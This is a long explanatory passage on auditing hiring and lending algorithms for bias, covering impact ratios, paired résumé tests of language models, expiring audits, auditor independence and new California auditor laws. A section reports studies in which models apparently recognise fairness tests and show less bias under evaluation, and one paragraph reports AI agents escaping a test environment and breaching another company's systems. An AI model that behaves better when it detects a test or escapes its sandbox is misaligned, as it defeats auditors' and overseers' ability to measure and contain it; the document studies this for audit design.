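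An auditor can distinguish a tool's errors from those of its human reviewers by recording the tool's output and the reviewer's decision separately. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and recruiters overturn the rejections of 30 men but only 10 women. The tool made the same number of mistakes for each group, but the recruiters corrected more of those affecting men. An auditor who looked only at the final decisions might wrongly attribute the disparity to the tool.

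### Does the score predict the right thing?

Validation means gathering evidence that a score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. An employer could score all applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with job performance a year later. The auditor would repeat the comparison for each group, because a score might predict performance well for men but hardly at all for women.

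Most employers hire high scorers, so they have no performance records for the people the tool rejected. They can compare scores with job performance among the people they hired, but those scores cover only a narrow range, which may make a good test look weak. This comparison also can't show whether the tool rejected capable people.

The choice of outcome is just as important. Developers train many models to predict a recorded outcome, called a label, such as whether an employer hired a past applicant. If recruiters favored men, a model trained on their decisions will learn the same preference.

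Error rates won't reveal bias in the labels if the auditor uses those same labels to measure errors. Suppose 50 men and 50 women did good work, but managers gave good ratings to all 50 men and only 35 of the women. A model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would appear to have no errors for either group. But its false negative rate, measured against the actual work, would be zero for men and 30% for women.

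This happened with a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the product predicted medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

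### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a valid score may cause a larger disparity than necessary. Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well but rank individuals differently. A less discriminatory alternative serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, and its existence can matter under discrimination law.

To search for one, an auditor first fixes the purpose and the measure of performance, such as how well a lending model predicts default. The auditor then builds variants by removing or replacing inputs, changing the label or adjusting the training so that it penalizes disparities as well as errors. Each variant goes through the same test on applicants whose records played no part in its training. Here is an invented result for a lender:

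| Model | Default rate among approved loans | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5.0% | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Without the school attended | 5.1% | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| With a strong penalty for disparity | 6.5% | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

If each default rate comes from 10,000 loans, chance typically moves it by about 0.2 percentage points. The lender therefore has no good evidence that removing the school makes the model worse. The penalty, by contrast, would mean about 150 more defaults per 10,000 loans, well beyond that variation. The auditor should test the chosen variant on fresh data, because the best of several hundred variants may have done well partly by luck.

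Upstart, a US company whose models help banks approve and price personal loans, allowed an unusually public search of this kind. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

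Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and proposed an alternative with a smaller disparity.

The final report recorded an impasse between the company and the monitor over whether the alternative performed well enough. The law sets no numerical threshold for "about as well". A lender can reasonably object that a small loss of accuracy becomes expensive over many thousands of loans, and a monitor can reply that a loss smaller than the measurement uncertainty may not be real. Agreeing on an acceptable loss before the search would prevent either side from choosing the limit after seeing the results.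 The reports let outsiders see the disagreement, which a table of approval ratios would not have shown.

### Disability and the limits of group statistics

Disability is hard to audit with any of these group measures. Many applicants do not disclose a disability, often because they fear discrimination, and the disabilities of those who do may have little in common. A timed game might disadvantage someone with a hand tremor but not someone who is deaf, while a video interview that analyzes speech might do the reverse.

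Suppose 100 applicants disclose a disability and a tool selects 50 of them, the same rate as for everyone else. The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 1.00, even if the tool rejects all four applicants who have a hand tremor. Splitting the group by type of disability would not help much, because a tool with a 50% selection rate would reject all four by chance about 6% of the time.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because US disability law focuses on individuals. An employer may have to consider whether a particular applicant could do the job with a reasonable adjustment, such as extra time or a different test. An auditor can have people with various disabilities try the product, check whether each task measures something the job requires, and request an adjustment to see whether the employer provides one before the tool rejects the applicant.

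## Auditing products built on language models

Some hiring products now send each résumé to a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. The instructions, called the prompt, might ask for a score, a yes or no, or a summary for a recruiter. The vendor often writes the prompt but rents the model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The employer may therefore control neither the model nor the prompt, although Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit.

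The employer may not know when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights and safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it.

Open-ended output also makes audits difficult, because the same model can look biased or fair depending on what the auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of sex and ethnic group. Five models estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model's salary estimates were higher for the male versions, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%. The job suggestions leaned only slightly toward management for men, so an auditor who checked only those would have found little bias.

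### The paired test

Language models are well suited to the classic audit study, in which two applicants differ in a single trait. An auditor can do it in five steps:

1. Collect real résumés without names, or write realistic ones, and match them with job advertisements.
2. Make two versions of each résumé that differ only in a signal of race or sex, such as the name.
3. Submit each version separately, with the prompt and settings that the product really uses.
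4. Repeat each submission several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently.
5. Compare the decisions and scores within each pair.

Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. They do not add new résumés, so the auditor should first combine them into one result per version of a résumé, such as the majority decision.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs. The product selects the white-named version 400 times and the Black-named version 370 times:

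| | Black-named version selected | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version selected | 340 | 60 |
| White-named version rejected | 30 | 570 |

In 910 pairs, both versions got the same decision. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If the name made no systematic difference, those 90 decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far they depart from an even split:

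(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

A result above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a result of 10 or more would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The auditor therefore has strong evidence that the name affects the product's decisions.

Black-named versions were selected 92.5% as often as otherwise identical white-named ones, an impact ratio (0.370 / 0.400 = 0.925) that passes the four-fifths rule. A z-test for two separate groups would miss the effect (*z* = 1.4) because it treats the 2,000 versions as unrelated people. Comparing each résumé with its own copy removes the variation between strong and weak candidates.

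Some of the 60 decisions against the Black name may be random rather than the result of bias. To check, the auditor can submit identical copies of a résumé and count how often their results disagree. The net difference, 30 selections per 1,000 résumés, is a better measure of the harm than the count of 60.

A paired test also can't detect every kind of disparity. If the prompt tells the model to reject anyone with a career gap, the model may reject more women than men, but it will treat a man and a woman with identical résumés alike. An impact ratio calculated from real applicants could reveal that disparity, so an auditor needs both tests.

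### How realistic prompts change the result

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple paired test and fail a more realistic one. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed in signals of race or sex, and every prompt included a warning against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

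The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, always in favor of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

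Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The commercial models' racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signaled race or sex changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or sex and made only ordinary comments about qualifications.

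Karvonen and Marks had more success when they found patterns associated with race and sex in the models' internal calculations and neutralized them. This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents a model would have to ask the provider to apply it.

The prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones the study tested. The exact gaps it found may not apply to current products, but the experiment is a good reason to test a product with its full working prompt.

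### Models that make decisions as agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as advancing an applicant or approving a loan. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each invented profile appeared under six kinds of name, associated with white, Black and Hispanic men and women.

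The researchers varied how much the prompt resembled an agent's work. In some conditions the model decided immediately, while in others it reasoned first, imagined a debate between two reviewers, or could ask for more information. But each decision came from a single request, and the models never used a tool or received the information they asked for. The experiment therefore cannot show whether bias builds up over a long series of actions.

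An early draft of the study contained an error that auditors could also make. The researchers compared the range of scores across six names with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so this comparison suggests bias even when there is none. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4, nearly all of which came from the error.

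After correcting it, Morla and colleagues found statistically significant differences in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt. All four were in hiring, and white men had the lowest scores in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The differences did not grow steadily as the prompts became more agent-like.

One combination had an impact ratio below 0.8. Sonnet advanced 50.0% of profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each rate comes from 24 profiles run twice, so the gap is seven decisions out of 48, which justifies a larger test but is too little evidence to judge a product.

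### Auditing a single decision

A group average can't show a rejected applicant whether race or sex changed the decision in their case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test that scores the applicant, changes the information about protected traits, and scores the applicant again. The auditor flags the decision if the new score falls on the other side of the cut-off.

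Barach tried this on a simple statistical model trained on US census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for selection. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with the protected traits changed, which was enough to advance. Overall, 8.0% of decisions flipped, but only 0.90% were rejections that would have become acceptances. The other flips were acceptances that would have become rejections, perhaps because older people tend to earn more and the test recorded everyone as under 40. The result can therefore depend as much on the choice of comparison person as on the calculation.

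The method could help an employer decide which rejections to review. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of the applicants who were wrongly rejected by the test's own definition, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. Correcting all the flagged decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to only 0.449, because other inputs, such as education and hours worked, were also related to sex.

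Barach's model had separate inputs for sex, race and age, which an auditor could change directly, but in a résumé the same information may be spread across a name, pronouns, clubs and colleges. A language model's answers can also vary between runs on the same résumé. Suppose it selects an applicant in 3 of 10 runs, and in 8 of 10 after the auditor changes the name. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time, so the auditor should run both versions many more times before telling the applicant that the name mattered.

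### Bias in everyday tasks

Agents also make small choices that no hiring audit would cover. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write scenarios with two reasonable options. The model then played 20 characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose an option for each one.

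The researchers tested 804 combinations of an activity and a trait and kept 506 cases with statistically significant differences. They could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference, so 506 out of 804 doesn't estimate how common such bias is. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the cases, though. When the researchers ran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices had the same order in more than 92% of cases for each model.

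In one experiment, GPT-5.4 chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, for 39.9% of Native American and Pacific Islander characters, compared with 57.4% of white, Black and Asian ones. If a personal assistant made the same assumption about its user, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving no record to support a later complaint. The experiment doesn't show that real assistants do this, because the model was playing characters whose group was already specified.

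Five hundred people made 8,010 choices about which of two cases more urgently needed review. When different people judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some dismissed a difference because it matched their own stereotypes. One participant objected when male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, saying that women are more attentive to children. Members of the public can point auditors to problems that specialists overlook, but voting is a poor way to decide which differences are harmless.

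### Why studies find opposite biases

Published experiments have produced conflicting results about which groups are at a disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored Black candidates. But in an earlier test with more than 360,000 résumés, summarized in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

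Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, selected only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant racial gap or favored Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Accurate experiments on a 2023 model and a 2025 model could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

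Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct earlier bias first overshot and then moved closer to neutral. This is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause. Newer models are not always less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in characters invented by OpenAI's models and found that bias fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

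An audit's result also depends on which decision the model is asked to make. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were more likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay. Some models offered women about 89 cents for each dollar they offered men. Whether a product built on these models favors women therefore depends on whether the employer uses it to choose candidates or to set salaries.

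An audit can reach different conclusions depending on whether the model gives a score or a yes-or-no answer. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), required qualifications had a detectable effect on scores in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, but on yes-or-no decisions in only 15. Names had no overall effect on the scores, though differences appeared for particular jobs and models. An employer therefore needs results for the job it is filling and the decision rule it will use.

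Researchers have also suggested that comparing candidates side by side brings out biases that do not appear when a model rates them separately. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for financial help. The models favored ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time but penalized some minority groups when ranking several together.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also tested their method's sensitivity by planting artificial biases, and it reliably found large ones but not ones as small as Lukk had reported. With extra data, they could rule out a ranking penalty of Lukk's size for hiring,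 but not for lending or triage. The reversal may therefore be real for charity requests and still not explain why hiring studies disagree.

The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race or sex did. Those listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so auditors should randomize the order.

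### Names and invented résumés

Most of these experiments rely on names, which are an imperfect signal of race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with three other signals: dialect, earlier conversations and a direct statement of the user's race and sex. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals pointed to racial bias in opposite directions. A test based on a single signal would have conflicted with the majority direction 32% of the time.

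The models often did not infer a user's race from a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, it identified 99.3% as Black when the prompt said so, but only 8.6% to 35.6% when the prompt gave a name common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. Four models recognized the intended race every time from the names that Morla and colleagues used. Auditors should run a similar check, because a finding of no bias is not very informative if the model did not infer race from the names.

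Names also convey more than race. Morla and colleagues found that one model classified people with Hispanic names as born abroad in 70% of its ratings, and another did so in 100%, so a bias against those names might be based on presumed immigration status rather than race.

Adding more signals of gender makes a résumé more realistic but the results harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained only about a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A model that responds to such descriptions could still harm real women if recommendations describe them this way, but that is a different problem from penalizing a woman's name.

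Invented or anonymized résumés can also leave out details that matter. Nearly all the résumés Keita and colleagues used had "Company Name" in place of real employers, so a model could not respond to an employer's reputation. Real résumés may reveal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks found that models favored candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges, so hiding names would not fully prevent racial bias.

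### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave better in an audit than in normal use if it can detect that it is being audited. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, and the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of open-ended answers.

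This is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and a tie is sensible when applications are otherwise the same. When the applications varied in quality, the models' output in only 2% of cases mentioned, unprompted, that they were being tested.

Other experiments give more reason for concern that audits may understate bias when models recognize a test. When the models Lukk tested divided $10,000 among applicants, the racial gap was $36 in an obvious test and $121 in a disguised one. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias in a task about donations. However, most of the models showed little sign of suspecting a test until they were told, and the task did not involve hiring.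 Auditors can still reduce the risk with little effort by submitting one application at a time through the product itself, mixed with ordinary ones.

### Results that expire

A Local Law 144 audit is valid for a year, but the audited model may be shut down sooner. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1. The study also repeated a fairness audit after a year and, separately, after five weeks. The results were consistent with the model's behavior having changed while its name stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes how it runs existing models but does not say when, so the cause remains uncertain.

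*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment, outside bias testing, on a dated version of GPT-4o. An effect that was strong in May 2026 was absent from all eight repeat runs in June, and the researchers considered an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a dated version name may not guarantee unchanged behavior.

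Updates also cause problems for audits based on past applicants. Suppose a product selects 40% of both white and Black applicants in the first half of the year, an impact ratio of 1.00. After an update, it still selects 40% of white applicants but only 28% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If equal numbers apply in each half, the ratio for the whole year is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. The product passes the four-fifths rule even though the version now in use fails it.

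*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that after an undisclosed update, a company may no longer be using the model named in its compliance documents. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets set standards. This works if the provider lets customers stay on the old version. Otherwise, an employer can only detect a change after it has happened, for example by rerunning a fixed set of résumé pairs every week. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Morla and colleagues could run 1,080 requests on Haiku for about $2.20.

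### What a repeatable audit records

Another auditor should be able to repeat the test and tell whether a different result comes from the product or from the method. That requires a record of at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | A general name such as "gpt-4o" can later refer to a newer version |
| Full prompt, including company details and selection rules | Small additions can create or remove a gap |
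| Settings, including randomness and whether the model reasons first | They can change both the answers and how much they vary |
| Date of every run | The provider may change the model between runs |
| Résumés, names and the order of candidates | A different set or order can change the result |
| Number of repeats and the rule for combining them | Random variation can look like bias |
| Form of the answer and any cut-off score | Scores, rankings and yes-or-no answers can disagree |
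| Every answer the model gave | Others can check the calculation after the model is gone |

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a guide to common programming mistakes, recommends using a dated model version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The auditor should also record the version of the vendor's product, because the vendor can rewrite the prompt without changing the model.

A model can answer the same request differently even under the same recorded settings. Morla and colleagues sent one request three times to a model with its randomness setting at zero and got two different decisions. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a change between audits would count as a real difference, and include some résumés with a planted bias of known size to confirm that the test can detect it. Any change to the model version, prompt or cut-off should lead to a new test,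 even if the last audit is only a month old.

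## Keeping auditors independent and results honest

A company that commissions a bias audit picks the auditor, negotiates the fee, supplies the records and often sees a draft before anyone else. It can influence the result at each of these steps, usually without saying anything false.

### Shaping a result without lying

A company can influence an audit without asking for a favorable result, by choosing an auditor whose method suits it. If one firm proposes to test every job separately and another proposes to pool them, the company can hire the second, knowing that pooling may hide a disparity. Auditors also know that an unhappy client can hire another firm for the next audit, which Local Law 144 requires every year.

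The company then decides which records to hand over. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.72. The employer leaves out 60 of the rejected women, explaining that their applications were incomplete. The women's selection rate rises to 180 / 440, or 41%, and the ratio to 0.82. The exclusion might be reasonable, but only if the employer treated men's incomplete applications the same way and set the rule before seeing the result.

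The employer can also choose the audit period that favors it. If the vendor updated the product in June, the employer can audit either the months since June or the whole year, depending on which looks better. It can defend either choice, because recent records describe the current version and a full year gives a larger sample. A company can choose a flattering measure too, as IBM did when it counted only the answers its face classifier was most confident about.

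Withholding bad drafts may be the most effective way for a company to skew published results. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.78 and the measured ratio follows a bell curve around it with a standard error of 0.04. A single audit has about a 31% chance of finding a ratio of 0.80 or more. If the company commissions four audits on separate sets of records and publishes only the best, the chance rises to about 77%. The published figure would mislead even if all four auditors were honest and competent.

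Contracts can also restrict which questions an auditor may ask. A recent example comes from AI safety rather than bias testing. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. The evaluation group METR also depended on OpenAI for computing power. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on state senator Jerry McNerney's website.

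A partial remedy is to register audit plans in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Before receiving any data, an auditor could tell a regulator which period and product version the audit will cover, what it will exclude and how it will calculate the results. The regulator would then know about audits that the company started but never published, and could ask why.

### The dispute over HireVue's audit

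A company can use a finished audit report to promote its product, as HireVue did. HireVue sells software for video interviews and job assessments, and critics had attacked it for analyzing applicants' faces. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced in January 2021 that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. In the same announcement, HireVue said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

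Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit report and argued in *Fast Company* that it did not support such a broad claim. The auditors had examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. They had not examined HireVue's facial analysis or its models for predicting employees' performance, which had drawn most of the criticism. Engler also objected that HireVue restricted how people could use the report after downloading it.

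The favorable conclusion in HireVue's announcement came from the auditors, but a reader would reasonably have taken it to cover the company's products in general. The auditors had little control over this once they had delivered the report. An audit contract could give auditors the right to correct a client's public statements about their findings, and a law could require all audit contracts to include that right, so that a client could not avoid it by hiring a more accommodating firm.

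### Deceiving the auditor

A dishonest company can show the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses on applicants. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. Their software recognized laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up, then turned them down on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the scheme by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

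The company can also falsify the evidence without changing the model. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed that a company could publish a selection of its records that looked fair but was hard to distinguish from a random sample. An auditor who receives only that selection may calculate every ratio correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

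Logs made during normal operation are a good defense against swapped models and missing records. Each entry would record the time, the input, the score and a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The auditor could then check that the fingerprint of the model under test matches the one in the logs, and that the number of logged decisions matches the number of applications. In the earlier example, the application system would show 1,000 people and the audit file only 940. A company could forge the logs too, but it would have to do so consistently and before it knew which entries the auditor would check.

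Auditors can use surprise queries to check whether the model a company provides for an audit matches the one it deploys. The auditor submits realistic applications through the ordinary application page, then runs the same applications through the provided model. If the two models disagree on 5% of applications, the auditor needs about 60 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A language model can give different outputs for the same application, so the auditor would compare the disagreement rate with the rate between repeated runs of the same model. Invented applications waste recruiters' time, so auditors have reason to send dozens rather than thousands.

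Goyal and colleagues found in an experiment with falsified responses that deeper access helps when the company might be altering individual answers. An auditor with access to the model can rerun logged applications and check whether the scores match. Rerunning them can't reveal records missing from the log, so the auditor also needs some evidence from outside the company, such as applicants' own copies of their applications and rejections.

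### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep commissioned auditors honest comes from pollution control in India. Certain industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution every year and send the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

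Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. The treatment group had a new system with several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no say over payment.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
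- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were close to the back-checks.

Engineers also took measurements at control plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

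Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The improvement remained when the researchers compared reports by the same audit firms in both groups, so it did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Plants in the treatment group also cut pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

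The treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain. A government that adopted only the cheapest part of the package could not count on the same result.

### What carries over to AI audits

Random assignment and central payment would transfer fairly easily. New York City could keep a list of qualified auditors, charge employers or vendors a fee and assign the auditors itself. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement for evaluators of advanced models. Its framework called for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to an analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). But random assignment needs a good supply of competent auditors, and a firm that understands résumé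 screeners may know little about face recognition.

Back-checks would also work for much of an AI audit. A second auditor could recalculate the ratios from the original records, and the threat of a recheck might be enough to keep the first auditor honest. If a regulator rechecks one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

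An engineer back-checking a pollution audit in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions directly, but a second auditor of an AI product who receives the same doctored spreadsheet as the first will repeat the first one's result. A useful back-check must therefore start from logs, surprise queries or the model itself, and it must happen before the vendor updates the model.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. The researchers could compare each report with the engineers' measurements, which were close to a true value. An impact ratio also has a correct value, given the records and a rule for grouping them, but auditors can reasonably disagree about the rule. Rewarding agreement with a back-check could push them to use the most common method instead of the most revealing one.

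The fall in pollution is the Gujarat result least likely to carry over to bias audits. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could punish the worst offenders if auditors reported truthfully. The regulator also knew which plants needed an audit, while New York City doesn't know which employers need one. Making auditors more honest would give the city better numbers, but employers might not change their tools in response, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio.

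### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws to regulate the auditors themselves, AB 1405 and SB 813. The bills changed a good deal before passage, so many summaries describe provisions that never became law.

California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), as enacted, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must list the California laws they audit against, any certifications they hold and the standards they follow, and explain the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy. They may redact trade secrets. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, and the law does not require auditors to pass an examination.

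After each audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report that describes the scope, results, evidence, possible remedies and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Such a report would have shown readers how narrow the scope of the HireVue audit was. But the audited company has no duty under this law to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so an investigator could still find out later what the company knew.

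Anyone may report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before being removed, the auditor must have a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional rules automatically satisfy the law's requirements on reports and independence, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. An audit firm may not punish employees who report its violations. This section of the law does not protect employees of the audited company, who are more likely to know about a swapped model.

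AB 1405 may not cover many bias audits. It defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. A review of how an employer prevents discrimination would probably qualify, but a calculation of impact ratios alone might not, because it measures a tool's results rather than the employer's controls. The law also does not require anyone to be audited. In its July 2026 analysis, the Assembly committee noted that California had repeatedly considered requiring independent audits of AI but had never enacted such a requirement. AB 1018, which would have required them for systems that make important decisions about people, was still pending at the time.

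Newsom has since signed SB 1119, a law on children's use of companion chatbots, according to the law firm FKKS. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes the bill as requiring independent audits. The register may therefore affect chatbot companies before it affects vendors of hiring software.

### SB 813 without its commission

SB 813 changed more than AB 1405 did. An early version would have given developers a defense against injury claims if a private body had certified their model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either would have let a company get legal protection from an organization it paid. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit carries much less weight and is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

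The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in July 2026 would also have created a seven-member commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. Legislators dropped the commission and both levels of standards from the final law. Deb (2026), writing for the philanthropic group Omidyar Network in June, had praised the two-level system.

The remaining provisions create a way to recognize expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend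 on the findings. Each year the organization must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes relevant to its independence.

The scheme is voluntary for AI companies, as the law states that it does not require anyone to hire one of these organizations or have an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents the law mainly as a response to the dangers of powerful AI, and its text does not mention bias. By contrast, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring yearly independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, though those audits are also about safety.

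### Supporters and critics

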